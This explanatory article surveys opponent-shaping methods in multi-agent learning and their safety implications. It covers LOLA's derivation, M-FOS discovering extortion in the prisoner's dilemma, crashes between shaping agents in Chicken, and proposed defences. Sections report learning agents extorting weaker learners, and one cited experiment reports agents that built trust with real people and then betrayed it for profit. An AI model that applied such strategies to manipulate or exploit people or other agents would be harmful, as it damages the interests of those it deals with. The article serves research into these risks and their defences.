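# FLAIR and multi-agent AI safety: opponent shaping as a risk and a tool

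## How a learning agent can steer another agent's learning

Opponent shaping is a family of machine learning methods in which an agent chooses its behaviour for the effect it will have on how another agent learns. "Opponent" is the field's conventional term for the other agent, which may be a partner. Researchers first developed these methods to get selfish learners to cooperate, but a shaping agent can also use them to exploit the other agent, as Lee, Wang and colleagues note in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026). Opponent shaping is therefore a subject for AI safety as well as game theory.

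Much of the work comes from Jakob Foerster and FLAIR, the Foerster Lab for AI Research, which he leads in the University of Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. According to the university's profile *Jakob Foerster*, the lab now studies machine learning that combines large-scale pre-training with reinforcement learning and search, and the foundations of meta-learning (learning how to learn) and multi-agent learning. Foerster's undated web page says he divides his time equally between Oxford and FAIR, a research lab at Meta. In June 2026 the university announced, in *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab*, that he would lead the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), one of two new labs that share £60 million of public money over six years. In September it called him BOLD's Founding Director and named FLAIR as one of the five research groups that BOLD brings together.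 BOLD's three announced themes are new ways of training AI, systems that learn to work with people, and robots; opponent shaping is not among them.

### Why naive learners defect

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy to earn more. The policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. It depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which the usual method moves a small step along the gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. This works well for one agent in a stable environment, but when two agents learn at once, each one's changes to its policy alter the problem the other is trying to solve.

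In a 2023 interview with the podcast TalkRL, Foerster identified two kinds of game in which it is at least clear what a good solution would be. In a fully cooperative game where one designer controls every player, the team can maximise its shared reward. In a two-player game of pure conflict, the designer can look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. No later opponent can then beat the resulting strategy. Mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, have no such clear solution. They can have many equilibria, some of them bad for everyone, and learning may lead to one of the bad ones.

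The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the version common in this literature has these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player who switches from defecting to cooperating lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other does. In a single round, defecting is therefore always better for the individual, but two players who both defect get −2 each, when they could have had −1 each by cooperating. When the game is repeated, a player can respond to what the other did before. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament in the 1980s, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so two players who use it cooperate in every round.

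The iterated prisoner's dilemma has a good equilibrium, but ordinary learners usually miss it. A naive learner improves its own reward while treating the other player's policy as fixed. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability *a* after the learner cooperates and *b* after it defects. Cooperating gives up 1 point of reward now and brings back an expected 2(*a* − *b*) in the next round, slightly discounted. At a discount factor of 0.96 per round, cooperation is worthwhile only if *a* − *b* is above about 0.52. Against tit-for-tat, the difference is 1. A policy with random starting values seldom reacts that strongly to its partner's moves, so each learner's gradient points towards defection and both learn to defect. Once both defect nearly all the time, neither gains by changing alone, so they stay there. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) traces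 this finding to experiments by Sandholm and Crites in 1996.

Answering defection with defection would benefit an agent because the other player would learn from it, but the naive gradient leaves out that benefit. On TalkRL, Foerster distinguished this from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent can already learn how its actions change what the other player does later in the same episode. Opponent shaping concerns what happens afterwards, when the other player trains on that episode. He gave an example from cycling in San Francisco, where he knew that Waymo's driverless cars were very passive, so he could ride more aggressively around them. A car that took his learning into account would occasionally honk to discourage this.

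### LOLA, step by step

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the method that started the field. LOLA predates FLAIR, since Foerster worked on it as an intern at OpenAI during his doctorate.

Call the two players' parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and their expected long-run rewards V₁ and V₂. Each reward depends on both sets of parameters. A naive player 1 updates by

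θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁

where δ is the size of the step. The derivative asks how V₁ changes with θ₁ while θ₂ stays put. But θ₂ will not stay put, since player 2 is learning too. If player 2 is naive, its next step will be

Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

where η is player 2's learning rate. LOLA therefore replaces V₁(θ₁, θ₂) with the reward that player 1 can expect after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step this is approximately

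V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

Now Δθ₂ itself depends on θ₁, because what player 2 learns depends on how player 1 plays. Differentiating through that dependence gives the LOLA update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

(The full derivative would have one more term, from the way ∂V₁/∂θ₂ varies with θ₁. Foerster and colleagues drop it so as to concentrate on the steering.)

The added term is the product of two factors. The first, ∂V₁/∂θ₂, measures how much player 1 gains or loses when player 2's policy shifts. The second, the mixed second derivative, measures how a change in player 1's policy changes the direction in which player 2 learns. Their product pushes player 1 towards behaviour that leads player 2 to learn things that benefit player 1. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) generalises this by writing a shaper's gradient as the sum of a "direct term"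 and a "shaping term". LOLA is the case in which the shaper shapes the opponent's parameters.

In an invented game, each player controls one number. Player 1 sets *x* and earns *y* − *x*²/2. Player 2 sets *y* and earns *xy*. For a naive player 1, any nonzero *x* only lowers its payoff. Its gradient is −*x*, so *x* shrinks to 0. Player 2's gradient is *x*, so *y* stops changing when *x* reaches 0. Forecasting alone would not help player 1, because the best *x* against any given *y*, present or future, is 0.

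A LOLA player takes into account how *x* affects player 2's learning. If player 2's learning rate is 0.5, its next step will raise *y* by 0.5*x*, so player 1's look-ahead reward is *y* + 0.5*x* − *x*²/2. The slope in *x* is now 0.5 − *x*, so *x* settles at 0.5. This lowers player 1's immediate reward by 0.125 but makes player 2 raise *y* by 0.25 at each step. In the formula, ∂V₁/∂*y* is 1, the mixed derivative of V₂ is 1 and η is 0.5, and their product is the constant 0.5 in the slope.

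Player 2 happens to benefit here because *xy* grows along with *y*, but the update doesn't require this. It uses V₂ only to predict which way player 2 will move and gives no weight to player 2's payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaping term favours conditional behaviour. Cooperating more after cooperation and less after defection raises the difference *a* − *b* that the other learner faces, and once that difference passes 0.52, the other learner's gradient turns towards cooperating. Each such shift raises the shaper's payoff by 2 per round. Unconditional cooperation would not change the other player's incentive to defect. Foerster told TalkRL that the first run of the first implementation produced tit-for-tat. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the result as learning agents rediscovering a strategy from game theory that nobody had programmed in.

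### What LOLA achieved

For the main experiment, Foerster and colleagues restricted each player to remembering one round. A policy then consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The game is simple enough to compute the gradients exactly, and they ran training 50 times. Pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat in 81.0% of cases, against 20.8% for pairs of naive learners. The LOLA pairs' average reward per round was −1.06, close to the −1 of full cooperation, while naive pairs averaged −1.98.

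The rewards are better evidence here than the percentages. If a fifth of the naive pairs had been cooperating, their average reward would have been about −1.8, not −1.98, so whatever the 20.8% measured in the naive learners' policies, it produced almost no cooperation. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled play, as they would in any realistic problem, LOLA's figures fell to 66.4% and −1.17 and varied more from run to run. The naive learners again earned −1.98.

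LOLA was also tested in two other games to see whether the effect was specific to this dilemma. Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict whose only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. With exact gradients, LOLA agents reached this equilibrium in 98.8% of cases, and naive learners never did. In the Coin Game, two agents controlled by neural networks move about a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns a point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners took coins of either colour indiscriminately, while LOLA agents learned to take their own colour around 80% of the time.

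All of those results pair like with like. Foerster and colleagues also set different kinds of learner against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, including a "second-order" LOLA that assumes its opponent is itself a LOLA learner. Each cell gives the average reward of the learner named in the row:

| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
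| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| **Second-order LOLA** | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

When LOLA plays a naive learner, LOLA earns −1.28 and the naive learner earns −1.54. Both do better than two naive learners playing each other, who get −1.99 each, but LOLA gains more (0.71 versus 0.45). This advantage over weaker learners was already present in the paper that introduced LOLA as a route to cooperation. It also gives everyone a motive to adopt LOLA, because a naive learner does better by switching whether the other player is naive or uses LOLA. In this experiment, both players benefit if both switch, since two LOLA agents get −1.04 each.

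Second-order LOLA earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than the −1.04 that plain LOLA would have earned, and it lowered its partner's score to −1.14. Foerster and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that LOLA against LOLA might be stable, at least among learning rules that follow local gradients, but said they had not proved it.

### What LOLA needs and what it leaves out

LOLA's update formula contains θ₂ and V₂, so the shaper must know the opponent's parameters and payoffs, and it must also know how the opponent learns. A real adversary would be unlikely to reveal these. Foerster and colleagues tried a version in which the LOLA agent instead fits a model of the opponent's policy to the moves it has observed. These agents still cooperated in the Coin Game, but less often, taking their own colour around 60% of the time instead of 80%. This version still assumed that the opponent learned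 by the naive rule. According to Lee and colleagues, later refinements of LOLA also required this kind of information about the opponent. Their own method, from November 2026, uses meta-learning to find an update rule that, once trained, uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs.

LOLA also looks only one step ahead. In the invented game, if player 1 cared about its reward two steps later and held *x* constant in the meantime, it would choose *x* = 1, twice LOLA's value, because *y* would have two steps to rise. LOLA therefore undervalues any attempt to shape the other player's learning that takes more than one update to produce a benefit, which includes most teaching.

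LOLA also assumes that its opponent is naive, so when two LOLA agents meet, each has a false model of the other. FLAIR's slides for *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, a later method by Lu, Willi and colleagues, call LOLA "inconsistent" for this reason, and also list short-sightedness and instability as faults. The instability comes from the second derivatives, which are hard to estimate from sampled play; *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) also reports their high variance as a problem. The false model did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but in some other games LOLA agents crash when they meet each other.

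LOLA is also hard to apply to large models because its matrix of mixed derivatives has an entry for every pairing of one player's parameters with the other's. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* states that the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters and is impractical for language models.

Foerster and colleagues tested whether opponents could exploit LOLA, but acknowledged that they had tried only opponents that follow gradients. They left for future work adversaries that use global search, which tries widely different strategies and keeps whatever works. They reasoned that because LOLA could exploit a naive learner, there should be ways to exploit LOLA too, unless it happened to be an equilibrium among learning rules. M-FOS, the model-free method on those FLAIR slides, later exploited LOLA, which showed that it was not such an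 equilibrium.

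## A learning algorithm that discovered extortion

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues published in 2022, replaces LOLA's calculated shaping step with trial and error. M-FOS tries different ways of playing against an opponent over a long stretch of the opponent's training, and it learns to favor those that bring it the most reward. "Model-free" means it needs no model of how the opponent learns.

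### A game whose moves are whole episodes

M-FOS plays an outer game wrapped around an inner one. The inner game is the ordinary one, here the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each move in the outer game is a choice of policy for one whole episode of the inner game. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, training went like this:

1. Both players start with random policies, each a short list of probabilities of cooperating.
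2. They play an episode of the inner game and collect their rewards.
3. The opponent updates its policy by its own rule. A naive learner takes one gradient step.
4. The shaper's outer policy, a small neural network, reads the policies that both players have just used and produces the shaper's policy for the next episode.
5. After 100 episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the shaper's total reward over all of them. Then a new opponent starts from a random policy.

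Because the total covers 100 episodes, M-FOS can learn to accept a poor result early if this changes the opponent in a way that brings higher rewards later. It also doesn't have to calculate how its play affects the opponent's next update, because it observes the resulting policy.

M-FOS still learns under favourable conditions. In these small games, the network receives the opponent's exact policy as input and trains against thousands of new opponents that all learn by the same rule. In the Coin Game, where policies are too large to supply this way, Lu and colleagues gave it only the record of the previous episode's play.

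They trained the outer network in two ways. One was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that follows an estimated gradient in small steps. The other was a genetic algorithm, which makes many randomly altered copies of the network and keeps the best.

### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

Each cell below gives M-FOS's average reward per round, followed by its opponent's. M-MAML is a learner that starts from a policy optimised in advance and then updates naively.

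| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −0.51 / −2.14 | −0.745 / −1.69 |
| **LOLA** | −1.03 / −1.02 | −0.73 / −2.09 |
| **M-MAML** | −0.84 / −1.52 | −0.67 / −1.86 |

The paper's main table reports the better result from two versions of M-FOS, genetic and PPO, against each opponent, so the headline scores don't all come from one version. The difference matters most against LOLA, which the genetic version exploited heavily. The PPO version only tied with LOLA, scoring about −1, the same as mutual cooperation. The genetic version uses global search, and Foerster and colleagues had not tested LOLA against that kind of adversary.

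The naive learner's −2.14 is odd, because a player who defects in every round never averages less than −2. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2, so averages of −0.51 for M-FOS and −2.14 for the naive learner mean that the naive learner cooperated in about 95% of rounds and M-FOS in about 40%. A player who always cooperates does at least as well as under mutual defection only if its partner cooperates in at least half the rounds.

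The naive learner stayed in this position because its updates lagged behind M-FOS's policy changes. M-FOS began with tit-for-tat, which taught the learner to cooperate. It then alternated between outright defection and a policy close to extortion, which still rewards cooperation but keeps most of the gains. When M-FOS switched to defection, the learner was still cooperating and lost up to 3 points a round. Its gradient then pointed towards defection, but a single step was not enough to make it defect fully, and M-FOS soon went back to rewarding cooperation.

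### How extortion works

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can fix the relation between both players' scores without the other's consent. Take the payoff for mutual defection, −2 here, as the baseline. An extorter plays so that

extorter's score + 2 = χ × (other player's score + 2)

whatever the other player does. The extortion factor χ (the Greek letter chi) is greater than 1. With χ = 3, the extorter gains three times as much over the baseline as its partner does.

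For this game's payoffs, one strategy with a factor of 3 is to cooperate with probability 5/7 after the other player has cooperated, and never after it has defected. Each time the other player cooperates, it gives up 1 point and gets back an average of 5/7 × 2 = 10/7 in the next round, for a net gain of 3/7. The extorter receives 2 points and gives up an average of 5/7, for a net gain of 9/7, which is three times as much. The long-run averages, ignoring discounting, are:

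| How often the other player cooperates | Extorter | Other player |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | −2 |
| Half the time | −1.36 | −1.79 |
| Always | −0.71 | −1.57 |

The other player therefore does better by giving in. In the terms used earlier for LOLA, the extorter holds the difference *a* − *b* at 5/7, or 0.71, which is above the 0.52 that turns a naive learner towards cooperation. Tit-for-tat holds it at 1 and corresponds to a factor of 1, an even split. A greedier extorter cooperates less often, but if its probability of cooperating falls to one half, the other player gains nothing by cooperating, which limits how greedy the extorter can be.

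Extortion in this strict sense can't push anyone below −2, so it does not fully explain what M-FOS did to the naive learner. Lu and colleagues removed the lag by pairing M-FOS with an opponent that sees its next policy and uses a thousand gradient steps to find a near-best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, and the two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, a pattern characteristic of extortion. As far as Lu and colleagues knew, no learning algorithm had discovered extortion before.

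The factor-3 extorter also averages −0.71 against a full cooperator. But Lu and colleagues did not report a factor, and a greedier extorter could get the same score against a slightly less cooperative opponent. The opponent in this test also had to play its best response to every policy, so it could never refuse a bad deal to get a better one.

### Other objectives and larger games

M-FOS extorts because it maximises its own reward. When it was rewarded instead for the average payoff of all players, it steered every opponent tested to full mutual cooperation, Christian Schroeder de Witt reported in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022). Schroeder de Witt co-authored the M-FOS paper and was then a postdoctoral researcher at FLAIR. The foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI, sponsored him during the M-FOS work.

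Under the average-reward objective, M-FOS gains half a point whenever either player cooperates, so it has no selfish reason to defect. But a naive learner would learn to defect against unconditional cooperation, so M-FOS has to keep its cooperation conditional for as long as its partner is learning. This is harder than cooperating unconditionally and requires the same skill that M-FOS uses for extortion. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* reports a similar result for language models after a change to the shaper's payoffs.

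A selfish shaper's effect on its partner also depends on the game. In the Coin Game, M-FOS scored 44.26 and its naive-learner partner scored −24.62, far below the 4.25 that two naive learners each scored when paired together. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) nevertheless describes M-FOS as guiding its partner towards socially optimal cooperation in this game, and the partner did learn to collect more coins of its own colour.

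Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, simplified M-FOS into a method called SHAPER. It uses a single network whose memory carries over between episodes, so it can track how a partner learns as well as the partner's latest moves. In a prisoner's dilemma of finite length, SHAPER averaged −0.1 and its naive partner averaged −2.8. Khan and colleagues call this play extortion-like, though strict extortion could not push a partner's score so far below −2.

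SHAPER also played "IPD in the Matrix", where agents roam a grid collecting Cooperate and Defect coins, and the mix each agent holds when two meet determines how it plays. SHAPER earned 22.44 per episode and its partner 21.49, compared with 5.56 each for two naive learners. It did this by picking up almost all the coins early on, especially the Defect coins, which left its partner mostly Cooperate coins. The partner gained a great deal, but partly because it had few chances to defect.

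Khan and colleagues wrote in their ethics statement that shaping tends to produce more prosocial results than naive learning in such grid games. Their own Coin Game result is an exception, since SHAPER scored 4.63 and its partner scored −3.35. They also found that trained agents in the Coin Game could hold back beginners just by reaching the coins first, so a high score there is not always evidence of shaping.

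### The argument for treating learners as vulnerable

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's article, Schroeder de Witt argued that capable future agents will probably take account of how others learn over many steps, and that M-FOS is a simple working model of such an agent. Unless restrained, it extorts weaker learners. He concluded that naive learning and LOLA are "unsafe for real-world deployment", and that researchers should look for such weaknesses and disclose them, as computer security researchers do, before anyone exploits them. He expected more powerful shapers to follow, perhaps including some that could exploit M-FOS.

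The conclusion about deployment goes further than the experiments. M-FOS exploited LOLA in a tiny game where it could see the opponent's full policy and practise against an unlimited number of fresh opponents. An attacker could rarely restart a deployed system thousands of times. In *Analyzing the Sample Complexity of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a version of M-FOS and derived that the amount of experience it needs grows exponentially, which would put large games out of reach without some shortcut.

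An agent might take a shortcut by practising on an imitation of its victim. The forum post *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* describes an experiment by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), who trained a neural network to imitate how people learn in simple choice tasks. They then trained agents to steer the imitation, and the agents' strategies worked on real people. An agent with a selfish objective built up trust and betrayed it for profit, while one with a fair objective led people to equitable outcomes. The experiment suggests that lack of access to the victim is a weaker protection than it seems, although the work was not called opponent shaping.

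The case for disclosure is sound even if the danger is distant, since designers can't guard against a weakness they don't know about. The comparison with computer security is less comforting about repairs, because a software company can usually patch a reported bug, but M-FOS exposed a weakness in the basic way that naive agents learn.

### Possible defences

The first of several countermeasures suggested in the Cooperative AI Foundation's article is punishment. A victim can defect, even though this lowers its own payoff, in the hope that the extorter will offer better terms. Press and Dyson compared this to an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Punishment makes sense only if the extorter might respond, because against a fixed strategy the victim just loses more.

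People sometimes punish extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program without telling them what they were playing. The students cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortionate programs and in 68% with generous ones, which never earned more than their partners. Every version of the game rewarded full cooperation, but the students gave up money to limit what the extorters earned. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

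In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether the students knew they faced a computer. When they did not know, generosity again earned more, even over 500 rounds. When they knew and played 500 rounds, extortion earned 30% more than generosity, and in the last 60 rounds the extortionate program averaged more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. So people punish extortion least reliably in long interactions with an opponent they know is a machine, which is the case that matters most for AI.

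An extorter may also have reasons to keep extorting when punished. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paired students and offered some of them a €10 bonus for finishing at least 10% ahead of their partners. Those who turned to extortion did not give in when their partners punished them. Excluding the bonus, they earned less than generous players' partners did in games where no bonus was offered, and extortion was profitable only because of the bonus. A company that wants its trading agent to beat a rival's, rather than just to make money, would create the same incentive.

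Naive learners are less able than people to resist extortion, because the naive gradient leaves out the benefit of punishing. Schroeder de Witt saw no punishment from the agents that M-FOS faced, except possibly from other copies of M-FOS. An agent that learned to punish to get better terms would already be doing a form of opponent shaping. Fixed strategies might also help, and *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" ones can foster fairness.

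An agent could also stop learning once it is deployed, but this protects it only if the policy it stops at is hard to exploit. A player that always follows tit-for-tat can be betrayed at most one more time than it betrays its opponent. M-MAML started close to tit-for-tat but kept updating, and M-FOS exploited it. When Khan and colleagues froze SHAPER's partners after two episodes, SHAPER defected against those that had frozen as cooperators. But an agent can sometimes keep adapting even after its parameters are frozen. The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) adjust to a partner within an episode without changing their parameters, which was enough to make them open to extortion.

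Refusing to deal with an extorter protects the victim only if it has a better alternative. When the stronger party can walk away, its ability to do so hurts the weaker one. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group dealt with two others and could replace either of them. Thirteen of 29 such players became extorters. They earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who did not extort, and the extorters' partners earned 16.1. A large company's agent with thousands of interchangeable customers would be in a similar position to the players who could replace their partners.

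Schroeder de Witt also proposed that agents report extortion to a trusted enforcement body, which would first have to recognise it. A single move is not enough to identify an extorter. The factor-3 extorter answers cooperation with cooperation five times out of seven, and Hilbe and colleagues remark that such strategies look inconspicuous at first. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that the formal definition requires an exact algebraic relation between the probabilities of cooperating. M-FOS only approximates that relation and changes its policy between episodes, so an inspector would do better to compare what each side earned over a long period, although outside simple games a lopsided result can have innocent causes.

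Training against shapers is the most direct defence, and Lee and colleagues built it into DUOS, their 2026 update rule. In each of six rounds, they held the rule fixed and trained an exploiter to earn as much as possible against it. The exploiter could see DUOS's current policy before choosing its own, which gave it a strong position. They then retrained the rule against a mixture of exploiters, naive learners, fixed strategies and copies of itself. This prepares DUOS for the attacks found in those six rounds, but someone with more computing power could search further and might find others.

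The forum post on manipulation and cooperation argues that such an arms race should be short, because second-order LOLA gained nothing over plain LOLA. M-FOS is evidence against this, since its genetic version used a different method and gained a great deal over plain LOLA. A race between equals may still end in cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, two agents that had learned to extort moved towards cooperation when they trained against each other.

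Extortion is a greater danger to people with less access to computation. Schroeder de Witt warned that if safety from extortion requires ever more computation, competition for it could widen existing inequalities in access to AI. He also suggested spreading M-FOS as a countermeasure, because it cooperates with its own copies. He contrasted it with human extorters, who do badly when they meet each other. Milinski (2021), in *Extortion*, estimates that this limits them to about 40% of a population. If everyone used M-FOS, there might be no extortion at all. But because M-FOS cooperates with its copies, its spread wouldn't be limited in the same way, and until everyone had it, those without it would be extorted.

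## Failures when shaping agents meet and when agents cannot coordinate

Whether the spread of shaping agents would end extortion depends on what happens when two of them meet. If their aims conflict, each may try to force the other to yield. Agents that want the same result can also fail to coordinate if they follow incompatible conventions. Changing the agents' objectives can resolve a conflict, but it cannot fix this coordination failure because the agents already share an objective.

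### Two drivers who won't swerve

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses to swerve or go straight. Lu and colleagues used these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Straight** | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

If the other driver goes straight with probability *q*, swerving earns −*q* on average and going straight earns 1 − 101*q*. Going straight is therefore better only when *q* is below 1%.

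LOLA averaged 0.94 against a naive learner, close to the maximum of 1, but −85.96 against another LOLA agent. The two drivers' payoffs cancel out unless they crash, so the second score means they crashed in about 86% of rounds. Two naive learners averaged about 0. LOLA improves on naive learning in the prisoner's dilemma, but in this game two LOLA agents do far worse than two naive learners.

LOLA's shaping term shows why. Suppose each driver's only parameter is its probability of going straight, *p* for player 1 and *q* for player 2. Then

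V₁ = *p* − *q* − 100*pq* and V₂ = *q* − *p* − 100*pq*

A naive player 1 follows the slope 1 − 100*q*, which points towards swerving once *q* passes 1%. LOLA adds

η · (∂V₁/∂*q*) · (∂²V₂/∂*p*∂*q*) = η · (−1 − 100*p*) · (−100) = 100η(1 + 100*p*)

This is always positive and grows with *p*. When both drivers are equally likely to go straight, it outweighs the naive slope for any η of 0.01 or more, so both become more likely to go straight. Each LOLA agent models the other as a naive learner that would give way under this pressure, but the other is applying the same pressure.

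Lu and colleagues observed that LOLA commits early, going straight with high probability after one update against most random opponents. This let it beat even M-FOS, 0.87 to −0.94, because M-FOS had to start from a random policy. When M-FOS could also learn its opening policy, it won 0.5 to −1.5.

### Three proposed repairs

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, called LOLA's behaviour "arrogant" and illustrated it with two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem. They pedal with forces *x* and *y* and try to minimise these losses:

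L₁ = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x* and L₂ = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*

Neither rider gains by changing alone when *x* + *y* = 1. LOLA riders don't stay there, because each pushes harder, expecting the other to ease off. With a learning rate of 0.1, the LOLA update (including the term the original method drops) settles at *x* + *y* = 4/3. If the riders push equally hard, each one's loss rises from 0 to 0.44.

Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) blends LOLA with LookAhead, an older method in which each agent forecasts the other player's next step without trying to influence it. SOS limits the shaping term so that its update never opposes LookAhead's, and shrinks the term further as the players' gradients approach zero. Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS agents converge to a stable fixed point, where every player's gradient is zero and small disturbances do not grow, if they start near it and use small enough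 learning rates. SOS also learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA did, but SOS agents still crashed in a later test of Chicken.

That test comes from Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), who tried to correct the false assumption with COLA (Consistent LOLA). Second-order LOLA only postpones the problem, because modelling a second-order opponent takes a third-order agent, and so on. In some games this sequence never converges. COLA avoids the regress by training two neural networks, one to produce each player's updates, until each network's output is the correct shaping response to the other's. In Chicken, COLA agents swerved when they had a high look-ahead rate, which is the learning rate a shaper assumes for its opponent.

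LOLA's false assumption that its opponent is naive explains at most part of its arrogance. Willi and colleagues proved that even agents with accurate models of each other can leave the stable points of the tandem game. In their Chicken test, "exact" LOLA, which omits the approximation in LOLA's formula, swerved even though it still assumes a naive opponent.

Like LOLA, COLA requires access to the other player's parameters and payoffs. Its solution also may not be unique. Willi and colleagues found two different pairs of consistent update rules for the tandem game. Two developers could therefore each train a consistent pair but deploy agents whose update rules are not consistent with each other.

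Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, offer an explanation that does not depend on naive opponents. They show that many shaping methods approximate a Stackelberg strategy, which is the best strategy for a leader whose opponent observes it and then plays their own best response. In Chicken, the leader goes straight and the follower swerves, so two players who both act as leaders crash.

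Their fix keeps the leader's reasoning but changes what the leader maximises. If each driver maximises the payoff of whichever player is worse off, both arrive at an equilibrium in which each goes straight 1% of the time. They then crash once in 10,000 rounds and average a payoff of −0.01. But this objective fails in Bach or Stravinsky, a game where two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones. Both concerts give the worse-off person the same payoff, so the objective ranks them equally. Minimising the difference between the players' payoffs works in that game but fails in another. Levi and colleagues know of no objective that works in every game.

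They therefore built Welfare Function Search (WelFuSe), which tries several objectives over many episodes and favours those that earn the agent the most reward. Against naive learners in Chicken, WelFuSe learned a selfish objective and did as well as exact LOLA. When it played itself, it abandoned that objective and avoided the crash, while exact LOLA agents crashed. That result conflicts with the one from Willi and colleagues, but Levi and colleagues used a look-ahead rate of 25 and a learning rate of 0.1, whereas Willi and colleagues kept the two rates equal.

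WelFuSe shows that an agent can have a selfish reason to adopt a less selfish objective. In the tandem game, two selfish leaders earn −30 each, while two leaders that protect the worse-off player earn 0 each. If only one is selfish, it earns −6.24 and the other earns −11.24, so each does better by giving up selfishness whatever the other does. However, WelFuSe learns from repeated episodes in which all the agents start afresh. This is possible in simulation, but real drivers cannot learn about crashes this way.

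### How M-FOS learned to cooperate with itself

M-FOS averaged −1.01 against itself in the prisoner's dilemma, which is almost full cooperation, and mostly played tit-for-tat. In Chicken it averaged −0.01. To get these results, Lu and colleagues first trained each M-FOS agent against only naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents that were also learning, until none remained.

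The schedule is meant to address the instability of agents that simply learn against each other in mixed-motive games, where the outcome depends heavily on where they start. It was inspired by a procedure from game theory for choosing among equilibria, in which all players begin with the same expectations about one another. The schedule gives M-FOS agents a similar common starting point.

This weakens Schroeder de Witt's case for spreading M-FOS as a countermeasure to extortion. The agents that scored −1.01 had trained together on a shared schedule, which independent developers would not have. Lu and colleagues also report self-play scores only for the PPO version, not for the genetic version that exploited LOLA heavily.

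In the prisoner's dilemma, separately trained M-FOS agents might still cooperate, because two agents that have both learned tit-for-tat need no further agreement. In Chicken, however, an M-FOS agent trained only with naive learners, against which it scores 0.97, has learned that opponents swerve. Two such agents could therefore crash, as LOLA agents do.

### Coordinating with a stranger

Agents with identical aims also need some common ground. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of an agent working successfully with a partner it has never trained with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, including Foerster, 2020) illustrates it with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

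Agents that train together in self-play settle on one of the nine levers worth 1. But nothing distinguishes those nine, so agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine and average 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with an unfamiliar partner because it is the only one both players can single out.

Other-Play makes agents find such choices by training them with partners whose labels it shuffles. It requires a list of the game's symmetries, meaning the ways of relabelling actions and observations that leave the game unchanged. If J is the team's expected score and φ is a symmetry drawn at random, Other-Play looks for the pair of policies that maximises

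E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

A convention such as "pull the third lever" fails when the partner's levers are shuffled, so training discourages it.

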